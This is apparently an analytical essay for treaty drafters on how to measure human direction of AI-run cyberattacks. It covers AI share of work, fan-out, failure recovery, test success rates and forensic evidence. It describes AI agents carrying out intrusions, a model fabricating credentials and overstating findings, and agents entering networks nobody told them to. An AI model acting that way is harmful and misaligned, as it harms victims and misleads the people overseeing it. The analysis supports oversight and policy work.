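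An unintended attack should therefore count, but the conditions for resuming training should be different. OpenAI already distinguishes malicious users from unauthorised actions by the model in its safeguards for Astra. A developer should have to show that attackers cannot get or misuse the model after a deliberate attack, and that it can keep the model within its assigned task after an unintended one. The treaty could define an unintended attack as an AI system entering a network that no person had told it to enter. Investigators would then need the agent's instructions, but would not have to prove what the agent was trying to achieve.

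## Counting the share of the work done by AI

Once an AI-run intrusion has a target, most of the work is still to come, and a drafter might care more about who did that work than about who picked the victim. Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in GTG-1002 could easily become a rule, for example that an attack is autonomous if AI did at least 90 per cent of it. The formula would be:

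AI share = units of work done by AI ÷ (units done by AI + units done by people)

This measure counts the share of the work done by AI and treats the rest as human. The result depends heavily on what counts as a unit of work, which Anthropic does not specify. In its full report, Anthropic credits AI with 80 to 90 per cent of "all tactical work" and people with 10 to 20 per cent of "total effort", while in its shorter post it credits AI with 80 to 90 per cent "of the campaign". These totals differ, because people who did 10 to 20 per cent of the tactical work, and also chose the targets and made the main decisions, must have done a somewhat larger share of the whole campaign.

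### One campaign in four units

Anthropic's full report includes two worked examples, a break-in and a theft from a database. Both list what Claude did and what the operator did, with times for each, which is enough to calculate Claude's share of the work in several ways.

The simplest method is to count the listed steps. In the break-in, Claude took 14 steps, from scanning the target to exploring its internal network. The operator took two, reviewing Claude's findings and approving the exploitation. Claude's share is therefore 14 out of 16, or 87.5 per cent. In the database theft, Claude took nine steps and the operator two, so Claude's share is about 82 per cent. Both figures fit Anthropic's estimate of 80 to 90 per cent, but this is probably a coincidence, because Anthropic did not arrive at its estimate by counting steps.

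Working time gives a lower and much wider range. Claude spent one to four hours on the break-in and the operator two to ten minutes. The human share was therefore between 0.8 per cent, if Claude took four hours and the operator two minutes, and 14 per cent, if Claude took one hour and the operator ten minutes. The database theft took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes, which gives a human share of about 1 to 14 per cent.

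Counting requests makes the human share of the work very small. Claude made thousands of requests at the campaign's peak. Suppose it made 5,000 while attacking one organisation, and the operators made six decisions, the top of Anthropic's estimate. If each decision counts as one request, the human share is 6 out of 5,006, or 0.12 per cent. The operators would have had to send more than 500 requests to reach 10 per cent.

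Counting decisions can give the opposite result. People made all three escalation decisions that Anthropic names (on exploitation, stolen credentials and what data to keep), so the AI's share of those decisions was zero. Claude also made many smaller choices, such as which flaw to pursue, and counting those would raise its share.

| Unit | Human share of the break-in | Human share of the database theft |
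|---|---|---|
| Listed steps | 12.5% (2 of 16) | 18% (2 of 11) |
| Working time | About 1–14% | About 1–14% |
| Escalation decisions | 100% (1 of 1) | 100% (1 of 1) |
| Requests | Not reported; probably well under 1% | Not reported; probably well under 1% |

A rule requiring "at least 90 per cent" without naming a unit could therefore include or exclude this campaign, depending on which unit the person counting chose.

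Measuring by working time makes an attack look more closely supervised when the AI gets faster, even though working time seems the most objective of the four measures. The Straits Times' *AI now carries out cyberattacks with little human input* quotes Lotem Finkelstein of the security company Check Point, who says AI does in minutes what used to take a skilled attacker hours or days. If a faster model did Claude's hour of work in ten minutes and the operator still spent ten minutes reviewing it, the human share would rise from 14 to 50 per cent.

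### How easily a step count moves

If the software in the break-in example had asked the operator to confirm each of Claude's 14 steps, and the operator had clicked "yes" every time, 16 of the 30 steps would be human. The human share would rise from 12.5 to 53 per cent, although the attack would be the same. If Claude had instead scanned another 1,000 machines and each scan were counted as a step, the human share would fall to 0.2 per cent, although the operator would have contributed no less. Either change could happen without any intention to mislead, but an operator who wanted to distort the count could easily do so.

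SC Media's *Dead drops in public* reports that Hugging Face recovered roughly 17,600 attacker actions from the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents. If a person had approved six stages of that attack, the human share would have been 0.03 per cent. Inefficiency inflates the machine's share, since an agent that tries a hundred wrong passwords has, by this measure, done more work than one that guesses correctly.

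A standard list of steps would help, and security specialists have one in ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the organisation MITRE. But people applying it to the same campaign get different totals. For GTG-1002, MITRE's page has 26 entries, while *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), Anthropic's study of banned accounts, counts 30 techniques.

Three of MITRE's 26 entries describe preparation: running servers, obtaining hacking tools and getting access to Claude. If we assign those to people and the rest to Claude, the AI share is 88 per cent. That is almost the same as in the break-in example, even though the human work there is reviewing and approving rather than preparation. Preparation does not count as direction of a particular intrusion, so a drafter would have to remove those three entries, leaving none that belongs to people alone. The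 only approval on the page appears inside an entry about stealing data.

Reclassifying a single step can also change the share noticeably. Anthropic's database example lists downloading the results as one of Claude's steps, but Guru and colleagues write that a human directed the final download to the attackers' machine. If both accounts describe the same download and we assign it to the operator, the human share rises from 18 to 27 per cent.

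The breach of Mexican government agencies shows that the AI's share of the work is a poor measure of supervision. Hackread reported 1,088 human prompts and 5,317 resulting commands. Counting each prompt and each command as one unit gives an AI share of 83 per cent, which is within the range Anthropic gave for GTG-1002. Yet this hacker supervised the AI much more closely than GTG-1002's operators did. The other published figure for the Mexican case, that Claude Code ran about 75 per cent of remote commands, leaves out a second AI, whose work didn't consist of remote commands. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed the stolen data and identified the next targets, and the attacker fed the results back to Claude.

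Claims of nearly complete automation also need a unit of measurement. Anthropic says AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in one of GTG-50014's data thefts, without saying how it measured the work. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that Google's threat researchers described an attack using a system called exploit_agent in those terms. "Fully automated" implies an AI share of 100 per cent, but the meaning of that figure depends heavily on whether the total includes choosing the victim, preparing the servers or using the stolen data.

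### Weighting the steps

One remedy is to give difficult or important steps more weight. There is good evidence that unweighted counts miss what makes an attack dangerous. In the study by Guru and colleagues, the median account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk ones. Across all 832 accounts, the number of techniques correlated only weakly with the risk score (r = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match). Moving from one system to another inside a victim's network made up 0.7 per cent of the recorded activity, but it was the best single marker of a high-risk account.

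A person can do a small share of the work and still contribute much to the outcome. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) describes a 60-minute competition run in which one person supervised four robots underground. The supervisor took direct control only to launch the robots and on five later occasions, but the paper calls the interventions "crucial" to how well the robots explored and to the final result.

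Difficulty is the easier weight to estimate. Drafters could weight each step by how long it would take a skilled person, which would also prevent an AI's share of the work from shrinking because it worked faster. If Claude's part of the break-in would have taken an expert two eight-hour days, ten minutes of human review would be about 1 per cent of the total, however quickly Claude worked. Somebody would still have to estimate those two days, and experts' estimates could differ a lot for an unfamiliar network.

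Measuring the share by importance is harder, because the choice of weights can decide the answer. If every step in the break-in has a weight of 1 except the human's approval, which has a weight of 13, the human share is exactly half. Someone who thinks the decision to break in is what makes the attack a crime might find 13 too low, while someone who thinks the approval changed nothing would choose zero. They agree on every fact about the attack, so more evidence would not settle the argument.

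Anthropic chose the weights in its own risk score, which gives up to 35 points for the threat from the attacker, 35 for the model's capacity to help and 30 for impact. Claude grades the attacker's technical skill, which is part of the first component. When Guru and colleagues removed technical skill from the score, the six highest-risk accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed. But a trigger has to sort attacks into two groups, and a small change in the weights could move an attack from just below the line to above it, even if its rank stayed the same.

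If a treaty used weights, an independent body should fix them before anyone applied them to a case, because a developer whose training run was at stake would benefit from giving human approvals a high weight. The but-for test is effectively a weighting too, but it avoids most of the bargaining over weights because testers can check the answer by repeating the attack.

### Work done by ordinary scripts

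Any count also needs a rule for actions taken by conventional software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent designed to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. An AI model plans the attack, while conventional modules do the scanning, exploitation and cryptocurrency mining. The 100,000 is a design limit, not a record of actions taken, because Symantec captured the agent's instructions with a decoy system that did not run its tools. The AI's share of such an attack would be close to 100 per cent if the modules' actions were attributed to it, but could be tiny if they were attributed to the people who wrote or installed the modules.

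Anthropic attributes the first three steps of GTG-1002's break-in, all reconnaissance, to Claude. Suppose the orchestration framework had instead run them as a fixed routine. If they still count as the AI's work, the human share is 2 of the 16 steps, or 12.5 per cent. Counting them as human work raises it to 5 of 16, or 31 per cent, and leaving them out makes it 2 of 13, or 15 per cent.

The best rule is probably to assign a script's work to whoever decided to run it, and to count that decision once. If Claude reads a scan and chooses a password cracker, the step belongs to Claude, even if the cracker then tries a million passwords. If the operator starts the cracker, the step is the operator's. Steps that the framework always runs in the same order drop out of the formula, because nobody chose them during the attack. The count then reflects adaptation, which separates an agent from a worm.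 Applying this rule would require logs that record why a tool ran, not just that it ran.

### Fan-out, or how many intrusions one person can run

Researchers who study how people supervise robots have a measure that avoids counting steps. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call it fan-out, an estimate of how many robots one person can effectively operate at once. The calculation needs two times. Unattended time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably while the person ignores it, and attention time is how long the person must spend on it before leaving it alone again. Then:

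Fan-out = (unattended time ÷ attention time) + 1

A robot that works alone for 30 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of help has a fan-out of 4, because its operator can help three other robots while it works alone.

For GTG-1002's break-in, the shortest unattended time and the longest review give 7 parallel intrusions per operator (60 ÷ 10 + 1), and the longest unattended time and the shortest review give 121 (240 ÷ 2 + 1). The range for the database theft is 7 to 73. The midpoints of Anthropic's ranges give 26 for the break-in and about 20 for the theft.

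Fan-out is 1 divided by the human share of working time, so it adds no new information, but it shows which changes in that share matter. When the AI share rises from 50 to 51 per cent, the number of intrusions one person can run barely rises above 2, but when it rises from 98 to 99 per cent, the number doubles from 50 to 100. Fan-out therefore measures how far AI has relaxed the limit that a shortage of skilled people puts on cyberattacks. It also indicates how much restraint to expect, since an operator running 100 intrusions can give each only 1 per cent of the working day.

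Fan-out is also less sensitive than a step count to trivial human actions. At five seconds each, the 14 extra clicks that took the human share of steps above half would lower the fan-out from 7 to 6.4 at the bottom of the range and from 121 to 77 at the top, where the operator spends only two minutes in total.

#### What the formula leaves out

The figure of 121 is almost certainly too high for a real operator. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood gave each student 18 simulated robots and had the students race to search mazes. When the robots could plan a route around nearby obstacles, students kept an average of about five active in a cluttered maze and nine in a more open one. Predictions based on how long a robot could work alone were too high. Students often stepped in before a robot got stuck, because they could see trouble coming or did not trust it. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) found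 that the two most common fan-out models still overestimate, and treats the robot's ability as only an upper limit.

Part of the gap comes from switching between tasks. Besides solving a robot's problem and giving it a command, the students had to work out which robot needed them and remember what it had been doing. Anthropic's two to ten minutes cover reviewing and approving, and may not include the time needed to switch between intrusions. If an operator needed five extra minutes to recall where each intrusion stood, the range for the break-in would fall from 7–121 to 5–35. Good summaries from the AI could reduce that time, and Claude did keep detailed records.

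*On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) objects that the standard fan-out formula assumes the operator moves neatly from one robot to the next and ignores false alarms. Claude's false claims about credentials and discoveries were such false alarms, and each one an operator investigated took time from other intrusions.

Failed intrusions also take up operators' attention. If the operators had spent ten minutes on each of 30 targets and got into five, each success would have taken an hour of their time. But attackers can neglect their agents more than someone supervising rescue robots can. Leaving an agent waiting for approval harms the attacker only if a defender notices it in the meantime, so an operator could start more intrusions than the number given by the formula and let some wait or fail.

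Uneven tasks make any single figure unreliable. Crandall and Cummings (2007) assumed that the robots in a team were identical and did independent tasks, and noted that mixed teams raise further issues. GTG-50020's attack on about thirty AI companies was fairly close to this simple case because, according to Anthropic, the attacker found one successful path and repeated it with slight changes. GTG-1002's targets ranged from banks to chemical manufacturers, so its operators probably had more to learn about each one.

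The number of victims in a campaign doesn't show its fan-out, meaning how many intrusions each operator ran at once. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that one inexperienced hacker breached 14 companies, but he could have attacked them one after another. GTG-1002 targeted roughly 30 organisations, but nobody can calculate its fan-out from that figure because Anthropic has not published the number of operators or how many intrusions each ran at once.

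Like the share of working time, fan-out perversely favors slower systems, because a slower robot can be left alone for longer. When Olsen and Wood made one type of robot five times faster, its fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6. If Claude had finished its hour of work in ten minutes, the lowest fan-out estimate for the break-in would have fallen from 7 to 2, although the operator could have approved just as many break-ins a day. Also reporting successful intrusions per hour of human attention would remedy this, because that number does not depend on the AI's speed. If every approved exploit worked, reviews of two to ten minutes would allow 6 to 30 break-ins an hour.

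The formula is undefined when nobody attends to the attack, because it then divides by zero. JadePuffer, an AI-run extortion attack that the security company Sysdig reported in July 2026, comes close to this case. Financial Express' *All about JadePuffer and why world's first AI-ransomware attack needed a human* describes an agent that handled the technical work from start to finish and wrote the ransom note. The article suggests that one person could in theory run hundreds or thousands of such campaigns at once. But a human had set up the servers, pointed the agent at its victim and given it database credentials stolen in an earlier break-in. Attention time should include whatever a person does for that victim, such as finding the credentials, but not preparation that serves many attacks, such as setting up shared servers. If the work for each victim takes an hour, one person can start about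 eight attacks in a working day, however well the agent works afterwards.

The Morris worm needed no attention after its release, so a high fan-out cannot show autonomy unless the definition also requires the system to adapt its plan. With that requirement in place, testers could measure fan-out much as Olsen and Wood did. They would give one person more practice networks than anyone could handle, then record how many agents were making progress at a time and how many networks they entered per hour of the person's attention. A treaty would still need a threshold, perhaps some multiple of what the same person achieved with conventional tools. Choosing it would be a political decision about how many attacks one person should be able to run, which reflects the danger much better than a percentage of steps does.

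## Recovering from failures without human help

An operator can leave an agent alone only until something goes wrong that the agent can't fix, and things go wrong constantly in an intrusion. A stolen password has expired, a tool crashes, or a machine that looked vulnerable turns out to have the latest updates. To recover, the agent has to notice that the step failed, work out why and try another route. It also has to keep track of what it has tried and what access it already has, sometimes over several days, or it will keep repeating attempts that failed.

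What counts as recovery depends on the goal. The attacker in the 2026 firewall campaign usually moved on to an easier victim when an exploit failed. That is a reasonable recovery if the goal is to breach any victim, but not if the agent was told to breach a particular bank.

### A simple model

Suppose an intrusion consists of n steps in a row. The agent succeeds at each step on the first try with probability p, and after a failure it recovers by itself with probability r. It therefore gets past any one step with probability p + (1 − p)r, and:

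Chance of finishing unaided = (p + (1 − p)r)^n

If a person stands by and always gets the agent past the steps it cannot manage, then:

Expected rescues per intrusion = n(1 − p)(1 − r)

The table assumes 32 steps, the length of a well-known test described below, and a 95 per cent chance of success on the first try. The last column also assumes that each rescue takes ten minutes.

| Recovery chance (r) | Finishes unaided | Expected rescues | Operator's time for 100 intrusions |
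|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1.6 | About 27 hours |
| 0.5 | 44% | 0.8 | About 13 hours |
| 0.9 | 85% | 0.16 | Under 3 hours |

The agent is equally good at individual steps in all three rows, so better recovery alone takes it from needing help in most intrusions to needing it in about one in seven. Even the agent that never recovers completes a fifth of its intrusions, because nothing goes wrong in them. One campaign can therefore easily include some intrusions that a person rescued and others that ran without human help.

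Recovery also depends on how many tries the operator allows. If an agent has a one-in-five chance of fixing a fault on each try, its chance of recovering, r, is 0.49 after three tries and 0.89 after ten. Its chance of finishing the 32 steps would rise from 44 to 84 per cent. A test that stops early will therefore underestimate the agent's ability.

The formula unrealistically assumes that all steps are equally hard and that failures are independent. A false belief about one machine can spoil several later steps, and a single unfamiliar defence can stop every run at the same place. The formula also allows only one route, but a real network often has several, so an agent that is good at finding another way around obstacles may do better than predicted.

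When failures cluster at one step, a little human help there is very valuable. If every run fails at the same hard step, a single hint could raise the success rate from zero to nearly 100 per cent. The intrusion would then depend completely on human help, even though it received very little.

### Which rescues disqualify an intrusion

People can rescue an agent in several ways, and the but-for test for approvals applies to each of them. The test is whether the intrusion would still have succeeded if simple software had replaced the person.

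| Rescue | Example | Could simple software do it? | Should it count as human direction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | The agent has frozen, and the operator starts it again with the same instructions | Yes, with a timer | No |
| Corrected fact | "That password doesn't work" | Often, by trying the password | Only if the intrusion needed it and software could not have checked |
| Repaired tool | The operator fixes a scanner that keeps crashing | Rarely | Yes, if this intrusion would have failed without the repair |
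| Hint | "Try the backup server" | No | Yes, if the agent would not have got in otherwise |
| Finished step | The operator gets through a login by hand and lets the agent continue | No | Yes, if the agent could not have done it |

An operator can restart the agent without directing it only if the instructions stay the same. An operator who stops the agent, adds "ignore the web server this time" and starts it again has given it a hint. If someone repairs a tool during an intrusion, the repair counts as direction of that intrusion. For later intrusions that use the tool, the repair counts as preparation, like the rest of the framework.

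A step can also be finished before the agent starts, as when JadePuffer's operator supplied stolen database credentials. Another AI can also do this earlier work. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one AI model taking advantage of progress that a different model had already made on the same system. An investigator who finds that an agent started partway through an intrusion therefore has to ask whether a person or another AI did the earlier steps.

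The operator may step in too soon, as the students supervising simulated robots often did, when the agent might have recovered on its own given another hour. Only a rerun without the help could show whether the agent needed it.

### Invented results in GTG-1002

In GTG-1002, Claude used detailed records to keep track of operations that lasted several days, but it was unreliable at noticing its own failures. Anthropic says Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work and presented some public information as critical discoveries. Good record-keeping probably made such errors worse, because if Claude recorded a useless password as working, that record would mislead it in every later session that used it.

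The operators therefore had to check Claude's results. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, an analysis by the security company Irregular, says this checking slowed the campaign and was one of the practical barriers to running it without people. Neither company reports how many of Claude's claims were false or how long the operators spent checking them.

A person who only checks results can still make a large difference. Suppose an agent notices only half of its failures and recovers from 90 per cent of those. Its overall chance of recovering from a failure is then 45 per cent, and in the 32-step example it finishes unaided 41 per cent of the time. If a person points out every failure without suggesting how to fix it, the agent's chance of finishing rises to 85 per cent, about double.

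This is a good reason to count checking as direction. The argument against is that much of the checking is mechanical. You can check a password by trying it, and Anthropic's report describes Claude doing that on the victims' systems. Claude could evidently perform the check but did not always report the result truthfully, and the framework could have caught some false claims by comparing them with the log of what happened. Deciding whether a "discovery" was worth pursuing takes more judgement, so a script would not be enough, though a second AI model might be.

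The operators' validation work should be judged task by task. Trying out passwords should probably not count against autonomy, because software could have done it. Sorting real discoveries from worthless ones should count against it if that kept the intrusion from failing. Judging whether stolen data was useful to the group came after the break-in and has no bearing on whether Claude could have got in alone. Anthropic has not published enough to show how the operators divided their effort among these tasks.

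### How quickly the evidence changed

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks published in February 2026, concluded that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. They ran irrelevant commands, lost track of the state of the operation and failed to recover from simple errors without human help. People also had to break the work into manageable pieces.

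*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report from the same month, found a similar weakness in much shorter tasks. Agents attempting a set of hacking challenges typically succeeded on the first try or not at all, because they did not debug their work or change strategy after an error. In the model above, their p was fairly high and their r was close to zero.

Both publications drew on models available at the time, and the next generation did much better. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attack takes 32 steps and ends with the theft of data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3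 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

Long runs like these test how well an agent keeps track of its own progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs on the same network with budgets of up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A model can't hold that much text in its working memory, so software compacted it along the way. If compaction loses something important, the agent may have to discover it again.

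The April figures also allow a rough check of the independence assumption. If all 32 steps were equally hard, an agent that averaged 16 steps before getting stuck should finish about 22 per cent of its runs, and one that averaged 22 should finish about 46 per cent. Opus 4.6, which averaged 16, finished none of its ten runs, and Mythos Preview, which averaged 22, finished three of ten. Ten runs per model are too few to prove much, and the token budget may have cut some short, but both results suggest that the models were getting stuck at a few hard steps.

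In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, double the April version's rate. This is weak evidence of improvement, because two equally good versions would produce a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour nearly one time in five. Better evidence is that the newer version also finished a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, and the April version had got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers.

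Irregular's CyScenarioBench is more directly relevant because it tests recovery from intermediate failures, along with planning and adaptation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 per cent for Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical. Astra succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, so its average on those nine was about 66 per cent.

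A small improvement at each step could produce a jump of that size. Irregular does not give the number of steps in its scenarios, but if each had 20 equally hard steps, the model's chance of getting past each one would only have to rise from about 94 to 97 per cent. The results also do not show how much of the gain came from recovery. Astra may have recovered more often, or it may have made fewer mistakes. Testers could measure recovery separately by planting faults, such as a tool that crashes halfway or a password that stops working, and counting how often the agent gets past them.

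#### The December result

The latest and most impressive result came on 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated network, which has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. An unrelated infrastructure problem ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

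AISI gave the models only an objective. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes how the models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and "built or repaired their own tools". An operator might have had to repair tools for an earlier agent. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, without human help. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier networks.

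The February finding is therefore out of date for the best models, at least on networks without human defenders. It may still hold for the weaker or cheaper models that many attackers use.

### What the tests leave out

Each of these networks was easier to attack than a well-run real one in at least one way. In The Last Ones, the model starts with access to the network, so it doesn't have to break in. AISI meant models to start Zero Energy from outside the network, but a configuration error let them reach protected internal services immediately, though without a login. AISI plans to correct this and to test both starting points separately.

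The absence of defenders is a more serious gap, particularly for a test of recovery. In a simulation where nobody is watching, an agent can fail and try another route without consequence, but in a defended network each failed attempt may raise an alarm. If each failure had a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone, an agent that failed 20 times on its way in would raise at least one alert 64 per cent of the time. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but no security team to respond. AISI's earlier networks did not penalise a model for setting off alerts either.

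Stealth may also be improving more slowly than other skills. In Irregular's short tasks on avoiding detection, Astra scored 52 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 51 per cent, although Astra was better at everything else. Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. Zero Energy was hardened, but its software lacked the latest updates, and AISI had turned off one set of Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation.

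In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. A trigger limited to well-defended targets would need a test with active defenders, which RAND also recommends, but there is less reason to wait for such a test if the trigger covers ordinary companies.

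The tests may also underestimate the models. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI calling its December results "a floor, not a ceiling". A better framework, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could produce stronger results.

### How often an agent must succeed

A trigger that applies when a model "can" attack without humans also has to specify how often the model must succeed. AISI uses an 80 per cent success rate when it estimates the length of task a model can handle. By that standard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could handle hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, when given a small token budget. The 80 per cent threshold is sensible for tracking progress, but an attacker with many possible targets can succeed with a much less reliable model, as the example of the 1,000 targets showed.

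Failed attempts are also cheap. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy cost $168. If each attempt cost that much and one in ten succeeded, each break-in would cost about $1,700. By comparison, the smallest ransom demand in the GTG-2002 extortion campaign was roughly $75,000.

But retrying helps only if another run might go differently, and GPT-5.6 Sol would probably not have solved Zero Energy however often AISI ran it. An attacker who wants one particular power company may also get only one good chance, because a failed attempt can warn the defenders. It is fair to require a higher success rate for that kind of attack.

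The number of runs matters too, because small samples leave the true success rate very uncertain.

| AISI test | Model | Unaided successes | True success rates consistent with the result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones, May | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
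| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

If a treaty required proof of an 80 per cent success rate, even 12 successes in 12 runs would not be enough at this level of confidence. But a rule that required only one success, with no limit on runs, would be too easy to meet, because a model that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 runs.

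A success rate of around 10 per cent seems about right as the threshold for attacks on ordinary organisations, with the number of runs and the budget for each fixed in advance. Over thirty runs, the chance of at least one success is 96 per cent for a model with a true rate of 10 per cent and 26 per cent for a model with a true rate of 1 per cent. Drafters worried about false alarms would therefore need to require more runs and more than one success. By this standard, Mythos Preview probably qualified on The Last Ones in April, two months after the Safety Report found that agents could not recover from simple errors.

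Testers should also run the same tasks with one human hint allowed. The Safety Report warns that evaluations can understate risk when an AI system fails at something a human could easily handle. Suppose a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time alone and 60 per cent with one hint. It would fall below a 10 per cent threshold for attacks "without humans", but an operator who spent a minute helping with each intrusion would succeed in most of them. AISI did not measure how much a person could add on Zero Energy, where the two Astra models already succeeded every time. The comparison would be more useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time alone.

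## Proving the human role, and how operators could distort it

Every measure of human direction depends on facts such as who wrote an instruction or whether anyone read a proposal before approving it. Testers can record these facts during a test, but after a real intrusion the evidence is split among several parties, and the attacker, who knows the most, has little reason to share it.

### What each party can see

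| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The model's provider | Prompts, the model's replies, the tools it called, and when | Work done by hand, with other tools or with other companies' models |
| The victim | Connections, logins and commands on its own systems | Prompts, approvals and who chose the target |
| The operator | Nearly everything, including who decided what | Occasionally, which model a reseller is really supplying |
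| An outside investigator | What the others hand over or leave exposed | What they withhold or never recorded |

The provider's record is likely to be the most useful one an investigator can get, but it doesn't identify which prompts a person wrote. An orchestration framework also sends prompts, which can reach the model in the same form as a person's. Identical wording across thirty targets suggests a template, and an irritable correction suggests a person, but software could send either. An investigator who treats every prompt as human direction will therefore overstate the human role.

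*AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) quotes Hugging Face, the victim of the July intrusion, as saying that it detected and analysed the attack "largely with AI of our own". But the traces on its servers could not show who, if anyone, had sent the agents.

Even the operator may not know which model carried out the intrusion. Anthropic describes a group, GTG-50021, that sold cheap access to Claude and secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model. An attacker who bought such access could name the wrong model in good faith, and a trigger aimed at one developer might then halt the wrong developer.

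Outside investigators sometimes get the operator's own records by luck. Cairn is an open-source framework that takes a target and an objective and coordinates AI agents to attack it. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes more than 20 Cairn control panels, probably belonging to attackers, that anyone on the internet could view. *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, covers the most active of these attackers. The hacker outlined some preferred tactics in fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The agents then tried to break into more than 1,200 shopping sites in four countries and got into over 100, typically after about 23 hours of work on each.

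This is better evidence of light human direction than anything published about GTG-1002, because outsiders could read the instructions and watch the work as it happened. Reuters journalists reviewed the activity and identified the victims, several of which confirmed an incident. But a control panel shows only what passes through it, so the hacker could have helped the agents in some other way. The "preferred tactics" might also include a hint that mattered. Other exposed panels apparently belonged to legitimate security testers, so a panel doesn't reliably show that an attack is taking place.

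### What speed can and cannot show

Anthropic based its estimate that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of GTG-1002's tactical work on the campaign's tempo, volume of requests and patterns of activity. In its full report, Anthropic says the tempo "proves the use of an autonomous model rather than interactive assistance". The tempo does rule out a person issuing each instruction by hand, since there were several a second.

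It doesn't follow that Claude was deciding what to do. At least three arrangements would produce the same burst of requests:

- Claude reads each result and chooses the next step.
- A script works through a list that somebody wrote beforehand.
- A person decides what to do each hour, and Claude carries it out.

At three requests a second, an hour between decisions covers 10,800 requests, so the third arrangement would look almost as fast as the first. High speed rules out a person at a keyboard, but it is about equally likely under all three arrangements, so it does little to show which one was used.

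Other parts of the record can distinguish them. The script is unlikely if each request depends on the previous result in ways that no one could have listed in advance. Pauses help separate the third arrangement from the first, especially a pause after reconnaissance followed by a changed instruction. But an operation may also pause because a tool is slow, the account has reached a usage limit or the operator is taking a break. The office hours that Anthropic's Jacob Klein described are probably better evidence about the people in GTG-1002 than the peak request rate is.

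Anthropic also noticed that Claude took in far more data than it wrote, and concluded that Claude was analysing stolen information itself rather than writing explanations for a human reader. That is plausible, but someone who gave Claude an enormous file and asked which entries were passwords would create the same imbalance.

Another problem with the estimate is that Anthropic's investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case, so Claude may have helped to estimate its own share of the work. The volume of data made this hard to avoid. But because Claude made false claims during the attack, the company should have had people check a random sample of the classifications and published the error rate.

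### Gaps in the provider's record

Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the attackers' use of Claude. Unseen human work can make a provider's estimate of the AI share far too high, but unseen AI work hardly changes a share that was already high. Suppose a provider's logs contain 1,000 actions by its model and 10 human instructions, for an AI share of 99 per cent. If the attackers also took 500 actions by hand, the true share is 66 per cent. If another company's model took those 500 actions instead, the share is still 99 per cent.

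The hacker in the Cairn case appeared to use both DeepSeek and Claude Code, so neither provider would have had the whole record. A self-hosted model, which runs on the operator's own machines, leaves no provider record. Investigators then have to rely on traces left on the victim's systems and whatever they can recover from the operator.

Stolen access also makes the human role harder to prove. In Anthropic's cases from 2026, attackers often used AI through stolen API keys, the credentials that let a program use a paid model. The French-speaking hacktivist GTG-50029 ran a campaign for a month entirely on such keys. The provider's records attribute the attacker's activity to the key's legitimate owner. If the owner is still using the key, the records mix both people's activity, which makes timing and pauses much harder to interpret.

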